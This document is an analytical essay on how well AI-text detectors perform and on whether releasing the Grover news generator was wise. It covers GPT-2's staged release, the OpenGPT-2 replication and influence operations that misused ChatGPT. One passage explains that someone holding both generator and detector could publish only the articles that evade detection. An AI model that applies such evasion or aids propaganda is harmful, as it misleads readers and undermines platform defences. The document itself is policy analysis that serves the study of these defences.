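Detectors have improved most in their false-alarm rate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

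Nobody knows who or what wrote most of these articles, so Russell and colleagues tested Pangram for false alarms on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release. It flagged five, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the newspaper sample. But the opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, and the rate could be different for local weather reports and sports results. Two of the paper's authors work for Pangram. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a competing detector, GPTZero, matched Pangram's label on 98.4 percent of the articles Pangram labeled human-written but only 78.4 percent of those it labeled AI, perhaps because the two products treat mixed text differently.

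Mixed labels need more caution. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both products have very low false-alarm rates when they label a whole essay as AI, but much higher rates when "mixed" also counts as AI use. Russell and colleagues counted mixed labels in their check, so their 0.1 percent figure already accounts for this.

In the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues also checked for made-up claims in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one in 41 percent of the AI-labelled articles and 5 percent of the human-labelled ones. An AI label is therefore a good reason to check an article, although the checkers found no made-up claims in most of the articles with that label.

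The best commercial detectors also worked well on recent models in other tests. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, although with samples this small the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. The choice of detector matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors, with Pangram first at 0.982, GPTZero second at 0.909 and most of the open-source ones further down.

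General-purpose models have caught up with these products. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written ones. Out of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's rates, the 10,000 articles in the earlier example would produce 97 correct flags and about one false alarm.

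Published news was somewhat harder. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. The models' labels matched Pangram's on 93 to 98 percent of them. Of the articles that Pangram labeled human, the models flagged between 0.5 and 5 percent as machine-written. Some of these flags may be correct, since nobody verified the authorship. But even at 0.5 percent, if all these flags were errors, the example would produce about 50 false alarms, and a third of its flags would be wrong.

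These results support part of Grover's lesson, that good generators make good detectors. Models that were more capable in general were better at detecting AI text, with a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models. But Desai and colleagues saw little sign that models recognise their own writing in particular, and models seem to detect other models' text about as well as their own.

Detectors can still fail on text from unfamiliar generators. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and trained detectors set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9 percent of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught more than 85 percent in 18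 of 20 cases, but in the other two they caught only 26.6 percent, for GPT-5, and 3.8 percent, for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. OpenAI's detector from 2019 missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites.

Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts in this study, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno used an older version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did. A rewritten abstract is also probably harder to catch than a news article that a model has written from a headline, because it keeps a person's ideas and structure. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran all 23 of their own detectors side by side, which caught at least 98.6 percent of every model's rewrites but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight.

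## Was it right to release Grover?

Releasing Grover was reasonable, because the model probably added little to what propagandists could soon get elsewhere. But the team's argument for release was weaker than it looked, and the published code helped two students build and publish the kind of model that OpenAI was still withholding.

### The dispute over GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version, 8 percent the size of the full model according to MIT Technology Review. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or adapt a model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the lab feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but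 it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most academics who worked on language complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the danger more seriously but also saw problems with withholding the model. Making a copy would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, so a delay would stop small organisations but not a foreign government, which Howard considered the most likely attacker. The people affected would also need the same tools to recognise and answer machine-written disinformation.

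On the other hand, a sudden release would resemble a "zero-day" in computer security, a flaw that becomes public before anyone has had time to prepare. Howard did not know which was worse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

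In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying their effects in between. The Grover team's own steps overlapped with it:

| 2019 | GPT-2 | Grover |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | Plan to publish Grover-Base and Grover-Large, and to give Grover-Mega and RealNews to applicants |
| August | 774 million parameters | |
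| September | | Grover-Mega open to everyone (17 September), RealNews still on request |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

Before the last stage, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy or jihadist Islamism.

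Applicants for Grover-Mega had to accept the University of Washington's terms, which forbade malicious use and made them fully responsible for any consequences. When the team dropped this requirement in September, it explained that several months had passed and that other large language models were public by then. It also thought Grover-Mega was of little use to anyone outside the research field.

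The two policies were more alike than the dispute suggests. In August, OpenAI named Grover as an example of a similar staged release. The main difference was that the Grover team, while restricting access to the finished Grover-Mega, published the code for training the model and rebuilding its corpus.

### Zellers's case for release

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, defended the policy in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. By then, more than 30 research teams had received Grover-Mega.

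Zellers argued that Grover could do little damage yet. A news article is several paragraphs long and draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, which gives a program many chances to make mistakes that people and detectors can find. Propaganda also has to keep to its intended message, so directing the program would still take a lot of human labour.

Withholding Grover might have made the threat worse. It would not have stopped a serious adversary, who could train a larger model. Researchers needed a strong generator to study possible attacks, and they could turn the same weights into a detector.

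### How dangerous was Grover?

The claim that Grover could do little damage is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Zellers and colleagues called the threats "real and dangerous". The essay also gives Grover's detection accuracy as 92 to 97 percent but omits that it was 78 percent when Grover had only a few examples from a new adversary. Platforms would also have to run the detector before it could protect anyone.

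The point about labour is better, since someone had to choose the headlines and throw out articles that contradicted themselves. But writing propaganda by hand also takes work, and a program that does part of that work is useful to propagandists long before it can do all of it.

Zellers argued that defence was urgent, although the current danger was low, because the real danger would come from bigger models. Researchers should therefore start with the weaker ones they had. This argument depends on the lessons from weak models applying to strong ones. They do only in part, since detectors trained on older models usually recognise text from newer ones but have failed badly on a few.

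The argument can also be repeated indefinitely, because whoever publishes the next model can say the same about the one after it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that such models did carry dangers and that this was a reason for more openness. If low danger and high danger both count in favour of release, the decision does not really depend on the level of danger.

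### The students who copied GPT-2

Zellers was right that copying was cheap. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size version. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported that the two students had no previous experience in language modelling and that their model performed similarly to the original on most datasets. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

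The students built their model on Grover's code. They changed it to match GPT-2's training objective and kept Grover's settings largely as they were.

Supporters of release can point out that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, withholding it gained only a few months. Critics can reply that copying was easy partly because the Grover team had published working code. The other replications suggest that Grover's code was not essential, although some of those groups may have used it too.

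The justifications also became somewhat circular. Gokaslan and colleagues justified publishing OpenGPT-2 partly by citing the Grover paper as evidence that large language models help to counter machine-written text. A few weeks later, the Grover team justified opening Grover-Mega partly by saying that other models were already public. It did not name them, but OpenGPT-2 was available by then. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this type of reason altogether. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, not whether someone else is about to publish the same thing.

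The low cost of training a copy of Grover also matters less for some attackers than for others. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps people most when they can apply a result but could not have produced it themselves. A state could easily train its own Grover, so the weights saved it very little. They were worth more to a small group that could run a model but not pay to train one. Among defenders, Facebook could likewise have trained its own Grover, but many university groups could not. The weights therefore mattered mostly to small organisations on both sides, but Zellers's argument covers only well-funded attackers.

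### Did defenders need the weights?

In the final version of the paper, Zellers and colleagues argue for releasing Grover on the grounds that it is an effective detector "even when the generator is much larger". Their results contradict this, since accuracy fell below 81 percent in those cases. Grover-Base was right only 71.3 percent of the time about articles by Grover-Mega, which is 12 times its size. These cases matter most because Zellers expected serious adversaries to train larger models than Grover. The results do give a reason to publish Grover-Mega as well as the smaller models, because larger detectors did better.

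Defenders could also have trained detectors on a model's output, without access to its weights. In May 2019, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of text for each combination of GPT-2 model and sampling setting. OpenAI trained its successful RoBERTa detector on such output. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hinder research. The essay does not discuss publishing output alone.

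A researcher who has only samples cannot adapt the model or try new ways of sampling from it, as an adversary would, and OpenAI found that detection depended heavily on the sampling method. Still, a large and varied set of Grover articles would probably have given platforms much of what they needed.

The weights could also help an attacker avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a test in which the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. Anyone with both the generator and the detector could publish only the articles that passed.

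In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate for real use, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In the earlier example of 10,000 articles, a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate on both human-written and machine-written articles would produce about 100 correct flags and 10 false alarms, instead of 92 correct flags and 792 false alarms.

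Zellers's argument borrows from computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, but there is no similar fix for readers' tendency to trust text that looks like news. Warning people to be more suspicious may also make them distrust true reports.

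Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They do not say whether Grover was one of them, and they deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication. Publishing Grover had some of those benefits, since its corpus later helped train models unrelated to propaganda.

### Who should set the rules?

The team checked every applicant for Grover-Mega itself, which took a lot of time, and Zellers acknowledged that it had made the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group could publish a larger generator the next day under different rules. In The Gradient, Zellers called for shared norms that would keep research reproducible, discourage people from publishing attacks before there were defences, and give those affected a say. One idea was to let the community study the code of a smaller model before reviewers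 voted on whether to release the full weights.

Zellers admitted that this sketch had problems. Reviewers of machine-learning papers are not usually experts on propaganda, and a vote would not bind a company that never submitted its model. Ovadya's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) looked at how other fields manage dangerous research and proposed institutions to support release checks that would otherwise be laborious and error-prone. The Grover team could have used such help with its applications. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2 also recommended better coordination between organisations and defended staged release as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits.

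The Grover paper adds little to this debate. One of its NeurIPS reviewers had high expectations after the introduction and found the ethics discussion "kinda underwhelming". The discussion was only part of the conclusion, and OpenAI's critics had already argued that generators could serve as detectors. The final version hardly changed the passage on release, except to drop the plan for public release and add that the team had released its models to researchers, with a reference to Zellers's essay.

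### What happened afterwards

There seems to be no documented case of a propaganda campaign that used Grover. This is weak evidence that the release was harmless, because someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. But Grover-Mega was unusual only briefly. OpenAI published the equally large GPT-2 less than two months after Grover-Mega became public, and much better models followed.

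Influence operations did use those later models. DC Weekly, the site with ties to Russia, used one of OpenAI's to rewrite its articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has four case studies of covert influence operations, including a Chinese effort called "Cyber Special Operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a group of accounts from Russia that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel.

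Grover writes news articles, so it would have been useless for much of this activity. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also used ChatGPT to tidy up lists of usernames, polish their internal work reports and write code to automate logins.

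These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether it was safe to release Grover. They do confirm the team's broader prediction that propagandists would adopt language models. Zellers expected serious adversaries to train their own, but these operators opened ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI can see only its own users, so operators who run their own models would not appear in its reports.

The reports also bear on Zellers's doubts about giving people access to a model without its weights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Zellers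 was right that such access does not prevent all misuse, but it lets a company notice misuse, ban the accounts and publish what it finds, which nobody can do once people have the weights.

A ban may not end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese operator used more than one AI model.

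A staged release works only while the developer controls the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only on its own servers in 2022. Its weights leaked 12 days later. The Grover team had taken a similar risk when it sent Grover-Mega to more than 30 research teams, relying only on an online agreement form to stop them from passing it on.
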